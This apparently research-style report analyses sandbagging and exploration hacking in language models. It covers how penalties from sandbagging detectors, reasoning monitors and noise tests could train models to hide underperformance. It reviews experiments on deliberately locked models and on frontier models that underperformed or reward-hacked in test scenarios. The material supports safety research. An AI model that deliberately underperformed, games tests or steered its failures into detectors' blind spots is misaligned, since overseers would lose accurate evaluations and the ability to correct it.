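# How training against underperformance detectors can teach models to evade them

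## What is sandbagging, and how does a detector of it become a training signal?

Sandbagging is when an AI model deliberately does worse on a task than it could. Developers worry about it mainly because they base decisions on test scores. Before releasing a language model, a company may test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and a model that sandbagged those tests would look safer than it is. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that a sandbagging model could also cause harm by doing its work badly. It could produce poor safety research, overlook attacks when its job is to monitor another model, or spoil the data that developers use to train later models.

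A low score alone does not reveal sandbagging, because a model that cannot do a task also scores low. A sandbagging model differs from an incapable one in how it would do under slightly different conditions. Suppose two models each solve 20% of a set of coding problems. If one of them solves 65% of the same problems after a trivial change to the prompt, it already had the ability. If no such change raises the other model's score, inability is the better explanation.

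Redwood Research also distinguishes hiding an ability from failing to acquire one. A model might behave during training in a way that keeps it from learning a skill its developers want it to have. It would then actually lack the skill when they tested it, so a detector of hidden ability would find nothing.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model is underperforming deliberately, so researchers rely on two kinds of evidence. One is a pattern in behaviour, such as scores that drop only when the prompt looks like a safety test. The other is the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, the text that many current models write while working towards an answer. A trace sometimes contains an explicit plan to fail.

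### Reinforcement learning

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then improve them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make better attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and its grade is called the reward. On a coding task, the reward might be the share of automatic tests that the code passes. The rollout includes the reasoning trace as well as the answer, so rewarding the answer also changes how the model reasons.

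GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Here R is the rollout's own reward. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, dividing by the full group size, is about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer in the group.

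If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) points out that only KL regularisation is then left to train the model. This term keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model.

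A weakness of GRPO-style reinforcement learning is that it trains only on the model's own rollouts. When developers fine-tune a model on fixed examples, they can show it good answers that it would never have written.

### Exploration hacking

A model could exploit that weakness by never producing the behaviour that training would reinforce. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that discovers an unknown security flaw in Linux while reading its source code. The model's developers then reward it for breaking into Linux machines. If the model never uses the flaw in any rollout, training can't reinforce using it, and the flaw stays hidden from the developers.

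The name for this is exploration hacking, "exploration" being the usual term for trying out varied actions during reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues define it with two conditions. They start from the set of models that the developer would be happy to end up with, and for each prompt they collect the rollouts that at least one of those models would produce with substantial probability. These are the target rollouts. A model is exploration hacking if both of the following hold:

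- **Systematic under-sampling.** On a non-negligible share of the training prompts, the model produces target rollouts with extremely low probability, so that training almost never encounters one. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, for instance, a group of eight would contain a target rollout about once in 1,250 groups.
- **Latent ability.** The model could produce them. Either it does so readily on a prompt with a similar meaning, or a small change to its weights would make it do so on the original prompts.

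Without the condition on latent ability, every weak model would qualify. Jang and colleagues present the two tests for that ability as heuristics open to improvement. It seems more of a problem that neither formal condition includes a motive, since their verbal definition requires an agent to alter its exploration "strategically", to influence the outcome of training. A model that had merely picked up a bad habit, and could do better with a differently worded prompt, might satisfy both conditions.

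Exploration hacking and sandbagging overlap, but either can occur without the other. A model can sandbag a single exam outside training. It can also exploration-hack while earning high reward, by sticking to rollouts that satisfy the grader but avoid the behaviour the developer wanted. The cases most relevant to this report are those where a model does both by underperforming during training.

### Detectors, and how researchers check them

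A detector is any test whose output counts as evidence of sandbagging. Three kinds have received most of the attention:

- A noise test adds small random changes to a model's weights and checks whether its score goes up, which would be odd for a model already doing its best.
- A weaker-model baseline is the least that a model ought to score, judging from weaker models that developers trust or from past trends, and a result below it is suspicious.
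- A reasoning monitor is a second model that reads reasoning traces and flags signs of an intention to fail.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of sandbagged rollouts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest rollouts that it flags. The share of its flags that are correct depends on both rates and on how common sandbagging is. If 50 of 1,000 rollouts are sandbagged, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 4% flags 40 sandbagged rollouts and 38 honest ones, so nearly half of its flags are wrong even though both rates seem good.

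To measure these rates, researchers need models that they know are sandbagging, so they train some. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a bad behaviour so that they can study it. A common type is the password-locked model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a password. This lets researchers compare what the model does with what it can do. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024 by training them to imitate a weaker model whenever the password was missing.

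Jang and colleagues reversed the arrangement by using a trigger that switches the bad performance on. The trigger for their 14-billion-parameter coding model is a line of code that loads a software package commonly used for safety tests. Without that line, the model passes about 65% of test cases, the same as before the special training. But when the line is present it passes only about 20%, because it writes programs that run without errors but contain logical bugs.

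A detector may have a higher true positive rate on model organisms like the ones in this study than on a model that came to sandbag in some other way. These model organisms reason openly about underperforming, and they acquired the behaviour through narrow training whose effects a small disturbance of the weights can disrupt. Jang and colleagues call the detectors' success on them encouraging but expected.

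### Three uses of a detector's verdict

Once a developer has a detector, its output can go to three different places.

The most direct is the reward. Let D be 1 when the detector flags a rollout and 0 when it does not, and let λ be the size of the penalty. The training algorithm then uses

R′ = R − λD

in place of R. Since GRPO compares the rollouts in a group with one another, the penalty creates differences where there were none. Two failed attempts that would have tied now get different advantages if the detector flags only one of them. False positives enter the calculation too, so the model also loses reward for some honest failures. (A noise test examines a whole set of weights and has no verdict on a single rollout, which makes it harder to fit into this formula.)

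A developer can instead use the verdict as a filter, discarding flagged rollouts before training on the rest. Filtering is gentler than penalising flagged rollouts, because a penalty directly trains the model to avoid them, while a discarded rollout has no direct effect on the weights. But the remaining rollouts have all passed the detector, so the model still learns to produce more of whatever passes, including any sandbagging the detector missed. Jang and colleagues mention a related worry, generalisation hacking, in which a model writes training examples that get through a filter but change its behaviour elsewhere once developers train on them.

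The remaining option is to use a held-out detector, which is kept out of training and run only at the end. Training can't fit the model to this detector's verdicts, so a clean result is stronger evidence that the model isn't sandbagging than a clean result from a detector the model trained against. This protection depends on the developer not using the verdicts to choose between models. A developer who trains twenty versions and keeps the one that passes is still selecting for models that pass the detector, though more slowly than by training against it.

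### How often frontier models underperform on purpose

The evidence so far suggests that leading models can sandbag when they have a reason to, but seldom do so in normal use. The second finding rests on fairly limited checks.

The most systematic audit is by Jang and colleagues (April 2026). They gave 12 leading models questions from a virology test. The system prompt was neutral, but the models could open files describing their situation. Depending on the condition, a model could read there that it was in reinforcement learning, why it was being evaluated, or how its accuracy would affect its deployment. Each model had 20 trials per condition, and another language model sorted the responses into categories such as honest answering, sandbagging for safety reasons, and exploration hacking.

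| Information in the files | Trials classed as exploration hacking |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 17.9% |
| Partial | 18.8% |
| Full | 23.3% |

With 240 trials per condition, those percentages correspond to 43, 45 and 56 trials. The count rises by only 13 trials from minimal to full information, which could be due to chance. The overall rate is more striking than the increase, since even the sparsest files led to the behavior in nearly one in five trials.

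The researchers had planted the files, and the scenario gave the models a reason to hold back, so that figure doesn't measure how often models sandbag unprompted. It also excludes models that gave wrong answers to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge, a form of sandbagging the researchers counted separately. In a companion experiment that put the same kind of information in the system prompt, that form was more common than exploration hacking for most models, and exploration hacking was rare when the prompt contained little information.

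Many models also opened the files and reasoned about what they implied for training, then answered the questions normally. Jang and colleagues conclude that the models had the strategic reasoning but mostly lacked the tendency to act on it. But in the companion experiment, where the prompt included an explicit strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by as much as 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45.

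Both of those models now have successors, and the main public evidence about these is what developers publish at release. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 in use had found no sandbagging, and in September it reported the same for Claude Mythos 5.1. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also had a grader model score a sample of transcripts for signs of sandbagging, 500 from chemical and biological weapons tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests. None scored above 1 out of 10. Zero cases in 800 would put the rate below roughly 0.4%, if the grader recognises sandbagging when it happens.

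In February 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* to an earlier sandbagging check on 1,000 transcripts. The check works only if a model that hides its abilities says so in its visible reasoning. As Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's position, a model might not mention sandbagging every time, but it would be unlikely to sandbag and never mention it. Mowshowitz doubts that this will stay true and expects it to fail when it matters most.

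Some of Anthropic's findings support the objection. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Its researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found cases where an early version of Mythos 5.1 apparently treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one. They did not consider these cases signs of serious misalignment.

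The successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, more often voices suspicion that it is being tested than other recent Claude models do (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that in 43% of audit transcripts the model's internal activity linked an awareness of testing to a concrete choice, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changed those choices. A model has to recognise tests to sandbag only on them, though it can recognise a test without sandbagging.

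Developers therefore have a reason to want something stronger than a check at the end, and the obvious candidate is a penalty that subtracts reward whenever a sandbagging detector fires. The model might then start trying, or it might keep underperforming in ways the detector no longer flags. The second outcome is concealment, whether or not the model intends it. No published experiment appears to have trained a model directly against a sandbagging detector and then measured evasion. The closest evidence comes from experiments on lying and on reward hacking (earning high reward in a way the developer did not intend).

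## Why might a penalty teach a model to hide underperformance instead of ending it?

Reinforcement learning should cure underperformance if the model sometimes makes a real attempt, because good work earns more reward than bad work. In exploration hacking, the model never makes a real attempt, so training has nothing better to reinforce.

A penalty for detected sandbagging lowers the reward of the sandbagged rollouts that the detector catches and leaves the rest alone, so training moves the model towards the ones that escaped. The penalty doesn't add any rollouts in which the model really tries.

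### When every attempt fails

Take a coding problem that a model could solve but is failing on purpose. Training samples eight rollouts, all eight fail, and each earns a reward of 0. Without a penalty, the model learns nothing from such a tie. Now suppose a detector flags five of the eight, and the developer subtracts 1 from the reward of each flagged rollout. The group mean becomes −0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.484, which gives these advantages:

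- flagged failure: (−1 + 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77
- unflagged failure: (0 + 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29

The three unflagged rollouts failed just as badly as the other five, yet training now reinforces them. Over many such groups, the model should get better at failing in ways the detector does not flag.

Making the penalty smaller does not help here. With a penalty of 0.01 instead of 1, the differences between rewards shrink a hundredfold, but so does the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so the advantages are still −0.77 and +1.29.

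A more sensitive detector helps less than one might expect. If it flags seven of the eight failures, the one it misses gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success would get in a group without penalties. If it flags all eight, the rewards are equal again and every advantage returns to zero. So in a group with no successes, the model learns from the penalty only when the detector misses a failure.

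A penalty can teach a model to hide underperformance only if the detector's misses follow some pattern. If the detector missed rollouts at random, the unflagged ones would have nothing in common, and the training updates from different groups of rollouts would mostly cancel out. But detectors tend to miss certain kinds of underperformance consistently, and training can steer the model toward those kinds even if nobody has noticed that the detector misses them.

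### When one attempt succeeds

Replace one of the three unflagged failures with a success worth 1. The mean is now −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.71.

| Rollout | Number in group | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1 | +2.12 |
| Unflagged failure | 2 | 0 | +0.71 |
| Flagged failure | 5 | −1 | −0.71 |

The success is reinforced most strongly, as the developer wants. But the unflagged failures are reinforced too, because the five penalties lower the average reward below zero, which gives a reward of 0 a positive advantage. The success would also have had a larger advantage, +2.65, without the penalty.

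The size of the penalty does matter in this group. If each success earns a reward of 1, training reinforces unflagged failures whenever the group's penalties add up to more than its rewards for success. With five flagged rollouts and one success, that happens when the penalty per flagged rollout exceeds 0.2. At 0.1, an unflagged failure gets an advantage of about −0.18 and the success gets +2.63. A small penalty therefore avoids rewarding concealment in groups that contain a success, but doesn't help in groups without one.

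### How often training encounters a success

The outcome depends mostly on how often a group contains at least one successful rollout. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, this happens in a group of eight with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that a rollout succeeds | Groups with at least one success | Such groups in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | about 40 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | about 390 |
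| 0.05 | 34% | about 1,680 |
| 0.2 | 83% | about 4,160 |

When the model's success rate is 0.001, about 4,960 of the 5,000 groups contain only failures, and the penalty determines what the model learns from them. When the rate is 0.05, a third of the groups train the model towards real effort, and every success that training reinforces should make the next one more likely. It is therefore much easier to train a model out of failing on purpose if it does so 95% of the time than if it does so 99.9% of the time.

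Redwood Research thinks how easily a model could keep its success rate that low depends on the task. Avoiding success is easy when the model knows exactly which action would earn the reward and that action looks nothing like the alternatives, as with a secret password that nobody would type by accident. It is harder when good and mediocre answers are similar, because random sampling will sometimes produce a good one. Reinforcing a mediocre answer can also make a similar but better answer more likely.

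This last point gives some reason for optimism about penalties. If the failures that escape a detector are the ones that look most like genuine attempts, a penalty would push the model towards nearly correct answers, where it is more likely to slip and answer correctly. But repeatedly reinforcing one kind of unflagged failure also makes the model's rollouts more alike, so it is less likely to stumble on anything better. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

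### How the incentives differ from reward hacking

Most experiments on training against a detector concern reward hacking, where the misbehaviour itself earns the reward. A model that rigs the tests on a coding task gets full marks without solving the problem. Suppose that a genuine attempt at a hard problem succeeds 30% of the time and that the penalty is 1:

| | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
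| Misbehaviour that the detector flags | 0 | −1 |
| Misbehaviour that it misses | 1 | 0 |
| Honest effort, on average | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In reward hacking, a hack that the detector misses earns the most reward, so more exploration makes the problem worse by making the model more likely to find one. Experiments that penalise lies are similar when a lie earns reward unless a lie detector catches it. In sandbagging, however, honest effort earns the most reward, so more exploration helps. Hidden underperformance earns more than detected underperformance, but training favours it over honest effort only if the model rarely makes that effort during training. Results from reward hacking may therefore overstate how often a penalty on sandbagging would backfire.

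There are at least two exceptions, one of which comes from false positives. In the table, the detector never flags an honest failure, but suppose it flags 4% of them. On a problem the model solves 30% of the time, honest effort is still worth about 0.27. But on a problem it solves only 2% of the time, honest effort is worth 0.02 − 0.98 × 0.04, or about −0.02, while a failure that reliably escapes the detector is worth 0. So on very hard problems, concealed failure can have a higher expected reward than honest effort, even when training samples plenty of honest effort. A smaller penalty would fix this.

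The other exception is a grader that can't recognise good work. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tests whether training can make sandbagging models do their best when the supervisor is weaker than they are. According to the abstract published by MATS, a research training programme, reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* reports that the models learned to write convincing wrong answers, and that almost none of the runs improved real performance on olympiad mathematics. When a grader gives poor work full reward, the model has the same incentives as in reward hacking.

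The Decoder also describes a run that used ten examples with verified answers, so the grader could not be fooled. That run failed too, because the models never tried the correct answers.

### Concealment without intent

The arithmetic above does not depend on the model being aware of a detector. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues published a framework for explaining why reinforcement learning sometimes fails to remove an unwanted behaviour. They argue that such a behaviour can survive without any strategy or awareness of training on the model's part. A model might sandbag to get deployed, because it is playing a character who lacks the skill, or because a developer locked the ability away. Whatever the reason, the sandbagging survives if training fails to correct it. They also warn that penalising clumsy attempts at misbehaviour can make the misbehaviour subtler without making it rarer.

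This kind of blind selection can work only if the model's failures differ in how easily the detector can spot them. Training can then favour the less visible ones. The share of flagged rollouts would probably fall gradually over training while task scores stayed low. The concealment would be fitted to the detector used in training, so a held-out detector that relied on a different signal would have a reasonable chance of catching the underperformance.

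A model that conceals on purpose could behave differently. It might work out what a detector is likely to look for and avoid it from the first rollout, so it would rarely be flagged or penalized. It might also anticipate detectors it had never encountered, including held-out ones. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model aware of how its reward works could choose a way of failing that it can carry out consistently, and could save its sandbagging for when it matters most.

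If a few rollouts include planning about how to avoid notice, and these rollouts escape the detector more often than the rest, training would reinforce the planning along with the underperformance. A developer who saw only that flags had declined could not tell whether the model had started trying, drifted into one of the detector's blind spots, or learned to plan around the detector.

### Locked models that resisted training

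The effect of the penalty is still an inference, but experiments support the other half of the argument, that a model which rarely succeeds can fail to improve under reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, to underperform on particular tasks, a process they call locking. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded good performance, with no detector and no penalty.

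The clearest comparison is on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics processor code. A model that was only prompted to underperform recovered its normal performance within 100 training steps, while the locked version stayed well below normal for more than 500. Adding examples of subtle underperformance to the prompt made the prompted model more resistant to training. Its final reward was 0.374 with no examples, 0.135 with one and 0.094 with three. Jang and colleagues attribute the weakness of prompting partly to inconsistency. This fits the table of success rates above, because a model that follows its instructions unevenly will produce more successes for training to reinforce.

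The strength of the lock also mattered. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, reinforcement learning raised the score of a model with 40 steps of locking to two or three times its initial level, while the training curve of a model with 180 steps stayed flat. The difference persisted across changes to the learning rate, the randomness of sampling and other settings.

Their experiment on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, shows that whether training raises a model's accuracy can depend more on how the model fails than on how reliably it fails. One locked model tried to pick a wrong answer, and its choice of wrong answer could vary. Training raised its accuracy from 25%, which is chance level, to over 50%. Another model chose its answers by a fixed rule that ignored the question's content, and its accuracy did not change. In a repeat with groups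 of eight rollouts instead of four, the model usually kept following the fixed rule, but in one run it stopped after roughly 500 steps.

Jang and colleagues attribute this to ties within groups of rollouts. A model that follows a fixed rule gives the same answer in every rollout for a question, so the group's answers are all right or all wrong, and the advantages are zero either way. The model can therefore score 25% overall without any group containing both right and wrong answers to compare.

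I'm not sure ties are the whole story.

The model followed its rule only about 80% of the time. If each rollout broke the rule independently, 59% of groups of four would contain at least one exception. The exceptions may have clustered on certain questions, which would leave most groups uniform. Brown and colleagues offer another explanation. To answer wrongly on purpose, a model has to work out the right answer, which keeps that answer readily available. A model can follow a rule that ignores the question without working out the right answer.

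In another experiment, Jang and colleagues locked a model with web access to search unhelpfully whenever a tag marked the question as part of an evaluation. They then trained it with a reward that had a large component for accuracy and a smaller one for using the search tool. On tagged questions, the model searched more often after training, but its accuracy fell. Plausibly, the tool component gave different scores to equally wrong answers, and training reinforced the failures that scored higher. A sandbagging penalty would also score some failures higher than others, so this result may be the closest these experiments come to the effect the selection argument predicts.

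Finer-grained rewards made resistance harder. When a programming problem has several tests, different failed attempts pass different numbers of them, so fewer groups have all their rollouts tied. GRPO also magnifies small differences. If seven rollouts score 0 and one scores 0.2, the better one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone complete success would. A large penalty can make this partial credit count for much less. Suppose five rollouts are flagged, two unflagged ones score 0 and one earns partial credit of 0.2. With a penalty of 1, the partial success gets +1.54 and the unflagged failures get +1.15, so training barely distinguishes them. With a penalty of 0.1, the figures are +2.39 and +0.38.

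### Could a few slips end the sandbagging?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, Ryan Greenblatt gives the main reason to doubt that sandbagging would last long enough for concealment to matter. If a model slips and makes one real attempt, training reinforces it, and the update may also make the model less inclined to sandbag elsewhere. The model then makes more real attempts, which give training more successes to reinforce. To stop this cascade, the model would have to stop withholding some behaviours while still never trying others, and Greenblatt suspects that this would be difficult to keep up.

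A cascade could be fast. Suppose, as a rough model, that the success rate starts at 0.001 and doubles on all problems after each group containing a success. The first success would take about 125 groups of eight to appear, the next about 63, then 32, and the rate would pass 0.05 after roughly 250 groups in total, which would leave the penalty little time to shape the model's failures. But if each success only improves the model on the problem where it occurred, the rate elsewhere stays at 0.001 and there is no cascade.

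The doubling is optimistic, because a sampled success can have little effect. Brown and colleagues say that correction requires several steps. Training has to include the relevant prompts, the model has to slip and succeed, the success has to change the reward, the algorithm has to turn that change into an update, and the update has to generalise. KL regularisation can weaken correction by pulling the model back towards its starting behaviour, which here is sandbagging. Clipping, a common limit on how far one batch of rollouts can move the model, can also weaken it.

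The earliest evidence comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which studied models trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers without the password recovered most of the hidden ability at writing code and explaining bugs. It did worse on competition mathematics, because the weaker model was so bad at it that the locked model rarely produced good solutions. When a model was locked to produce random text instead, reinforcement learning failed because there were no good answers to reward.

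These results fit the selection argument well, but they only partly support a cascade. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt describes reinforcement learning on these models as reasonably but not extremely sample-efficient, and counts that as some evidence against a rapid cascade. The team also trained locked models on answers of middling quality. If the first few answers had weakened a general tendency to underperform, a model trained on only those few should have done better than one trained on many. Any such advantage was small and inconsistent.

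Results from training on good demonstrations are more encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations in one subject often unlocked performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. So training on a good answer can end underperformance across many subjects, but in a cascade the model has to produce that answer itself.

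Password-locked models may also be unusually likely to let good performance slip through. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the weak model had learned from the strong model's answers, which left some traces of good performance that training could use. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might show fewer of these traces.

More recent experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues count against an easy cascade. In one, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to accept false health claims even though it knew the correct answers, then rewarded it for detecting the false claims. They used a variant of GRPO that still learns from groups in which every rollout fails, so tied rewards could not preserve the trained behavior. With a judge that made no errors, the model's detection rate rose from about 8% to 74% over 6,380 steps and was still climbing. A model that had not been trained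 to accept the false claims had levelled off near 90% much earlier.

Weaker judges slowed the recovery further. When a judge penalised only 10% of the accepted lies, accepting a lie earned 0.9 on average, against 1 for catching it, so the incentive to improve was small. Language model judges did slightly worse than simulated judges with the same catch rate. Brown and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a language model judge's mistakes cluster on particular questions. Failures on those questions would then always go unpunished, giving the judge the kind of systematic blind spot that concealment needs.

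Their other experiment bears on the assumption that a cascade relies on most, that improvement on some tasks spreads to others. Two copies of a model debated multiple-choice questions, with instructions to sandbag on health questions, which made up about 14% of them. The copies sandbagged clumsily, often giving away what they were doing, and the judges penalised them for it. Yet their accuracy on health questions recovered slowly, because improvement on the other questions hardly carried over. Improvement carried over almost perfectly when the researchers removed the instruction. When they kept it but made health questions half of the training, accuracy on both kinds of question recovered at the same rate.

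Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting. They tentatively suggest that a model that begins by reasoning about sandbagging ends up in a context where its training on other questions no longer applies. The instruction stayed in the prompt throughout, so the result may not carry over to a model whose tendency to sandbag is in its weights.

The debates also provide a little evidence against concealment. The penalties fell mostly on visible sandbagging, and the models followed the sandbagging instruction less often as training went on. But the judges were scoring debates and the researchers were tracking accuracy, so it is unclear whether the remaining sandbagging had become harder to spot.

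## What would a penalty based on noise tests reward?

Noise tests work on a model's weights instead of its words, so they could expose underperformance that leaves no trace in any rollout. They rely on the surprising fact that adding a little noise to a sandbagging model's weights can make it score better.

To run the test, a developer adds a random number to every weight, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then runs the usual benchmark. The developer repeats this over a range of σ (a sweep) and with several random seeds, because a single draw may fail to reveal sandbagging. As σ grows, an honest model's score should hold steady and then fall, while a sandbagging model's score may rise before it falls.

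This is probably because suppression is more fragile than ability. A sandbagging model has to detect when to fail and then produce something other than its best answer. Those steps may depend on one instruction or a short round of fine-tuning, whereas the ability comes from much longer training. Noise damages both, but if the suppression breaks first, the model can produce good answers.

### Results on models known to sandbag

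Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed the test in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* and tried it on eight open-weight models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. Some models were told to do badly, and others were password-locked. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school science, hazardous knowledge, yes-or-no questions and grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Each test swept σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five seeds at each step, for a total of about 500 noised copies.

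The improvement ratio is the best noised score divided by the normal score. Average ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models. Even a single-seed sweep often worked. In 61% of such sweeps on Llama 3 8B, the sandbagging model improved by more than the honest version ever had, and the figure was 100% for a password-locked Mistral 7B.

The ratio can exaggerate how much ability the noise has revealed. A ratio of 10.3 means the model normally scored below 10% on multiple-choice questions where guessing gives about 25%. Noise that only made its answers random would have multiplied its score by at least 2.5. GSM8K is better evidence because a random number is almost never the right answer. There, the models told or trained to sandbag had ratios from 1.8 to 5.0.

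The most realistic case involved Mistral Large, which was told to do its best but read a developer's note saying it would lose its arithmetic skills if it scored too well. It solved 20 of 30 GSM8K problems. Two noised copies solved all 30, and neither mentioned the note in its reasoning. But deleting a phrase about monitoring from the prompt also restored full performance, so this sandbagging was easy to disrupt.

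Jang and colleagues ran a noise test on their locked coding model in 2026. They added noise only to the LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning can train while the rest stay fixed. They tested noise levels (σ) from 0 to 0.03 with three seeds. With the trigger present, accuracy rose at noise levels up to about 0.02 and then collapsed. Without the trigger, it fell steadily. If the lock was stored in the adapter, adding noise only there may have made the test easier. With a model that had come to sandbag by itself, a developer would not know which weights to add noise to.

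The UK AI Security Institute got much weaker results in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where one team built sandbagging models and another tried to find them. It tried noise only after the game, on the two models it knew to be sandbagging. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on the others. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation between results, and a ratio of 1.094 would not stand out among the honest models that Tice and colleagues tested. The Institute had seen ratios of about 2 in models that were only prompted to sandbag. It judged the method unreliable and hard to calibrate, and found that it needed a lot of compute on long tasks because each noise level and seed requires its own run.

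Sandbagging therefore already varies in how well it withstands noise, even though nobody has trained it to. A penalty could select on that variation.

Calibration is difficult partly because no single noise level suits every model. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the best noise level (σ) ranged from 0.0004 for Mistral 7B on general knowledge to 0.0052 for a password-locked DeepSeek model on mathematics. Testing more seeds kept raising the best score, but the rate varied across models. Sensitivity to noise also depends on training details unrelated to sandbagging. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares models trained with two optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights. The optimiser that produces the more noise-resistant model changes as the amount of training data grows. Under strong noise, this switch comes earlier in larger models.

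### Honest models can improve too

The test assumes that noise almost never makes an honest model much better. Gan and Isola (2026) found many exceptions in *Neural Thickets*. They added noise with σ = 0.005 to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and measured the share of noised copies that matched or beat the original. From the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion-parameter one, that share grew from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

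They concluded that the noise was not undoing sandbagging. Their best evidence is that a method built on noised copies also improved the OLMo 3 7B base model, whose training data and recipe are public and contain no deliberate sandbagging.

Some of the gains are superficial. When 50 selected copies of a 3-billion-parameter model voted on GSM8K answers, 19.0% of the answers became correct only because their format improved, while 12.3% corrected problems that the original model had got wrong. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then matched or exceeded most of them on reasoning tasks without changing the model's weights, by adding a fixed random bias to its scores for possible next words. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection of the copies that do well, and voting.

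A noise test picks the best of many copies rather than taking a vote among them, so it favours lucky copies. Suppose an honest model has a true accuracy of 60% on a benchmark of 100 questions, and noise changes which questions it gets right without changing its ability. Scores would typically vary by about 5 points, and the best of 500 independent copies would score around 75. Real copies resemble one another, so the effect should be smaller. The developer can remove this effect by retesting the winning copy on fresh questions, though any gain from better formatting would remain.

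Gan and Isola also found that noise which helps on one task tends to hurt on others. This suggests testing whether the same noised copy of a model improves on several suspicious tasks at once, as it should if the noise has broken a general tendency to underperform. Nobody seems to have tried this on sandbagging models.

### What closing the gap rewards

The simplest penalty is the gap between the best noised score, N, and the normal score, S. With a penalty weight of λ, the developer would maximise

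J = S − λ(N − S)

whenever N is larger than S. Take a model that scores 30 normally and 55 under noise, with λ = 1:

| Model | Normal score | Best noised score | Gap | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 55 | 25 | 5 |
| Making a full effort | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Underperforming in a way that noise no longer disturbs | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The last two models receive the same penalty, but real effort yields a higher J because the full objective also includes the normal score. Raising S by one point adds 1 + λ to J, while lowering N by one point adds λ. With λ = 0.1, a point of real improvement adds eleven times as much as a point of concealment. With λ = 10, it adds only 1.1 times as much, so a heavy penalty weakens the incentive to choose real effort over concealment.

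That preference helps only if training can raise S. In exploration hacking it usually can't, so lowering N may be the only improvement it can make.

N can fall in two ways. The suppression can become robust enough that noise no longer breaks it, or the ability can become so fragile that noise destroys both together. In either case, the model would pass the noise test and still score 30. KL regularisation would not necessarily prevent this, because neither change has to alter the model's outputs without noise.

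All of this is inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

### One score for a whole set of weights

The gap is measured for a set of weights over a whole benchmark, so it is unclear which rollouts to penalize. Subtracting it from every rollout's reward has no effect in GRPO. All the rollouts in a group come from the same weights, so each would lose the same 25 points. The group mean would also drop by 25, leaving every advantage unchanged. Measuring a separate gap for each prompt doesn't help, since a group contains rollouts for only one prompt and they would all still get the same penalty.

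To make the gap count as a reward, the training algorithm has to compare different sets of weights. Evolution strategies do this. At each step, they create a number of noised copies of the model, score each copy, and move the weights towards the noise that did better than average:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (Zᵢ × εᵢ)

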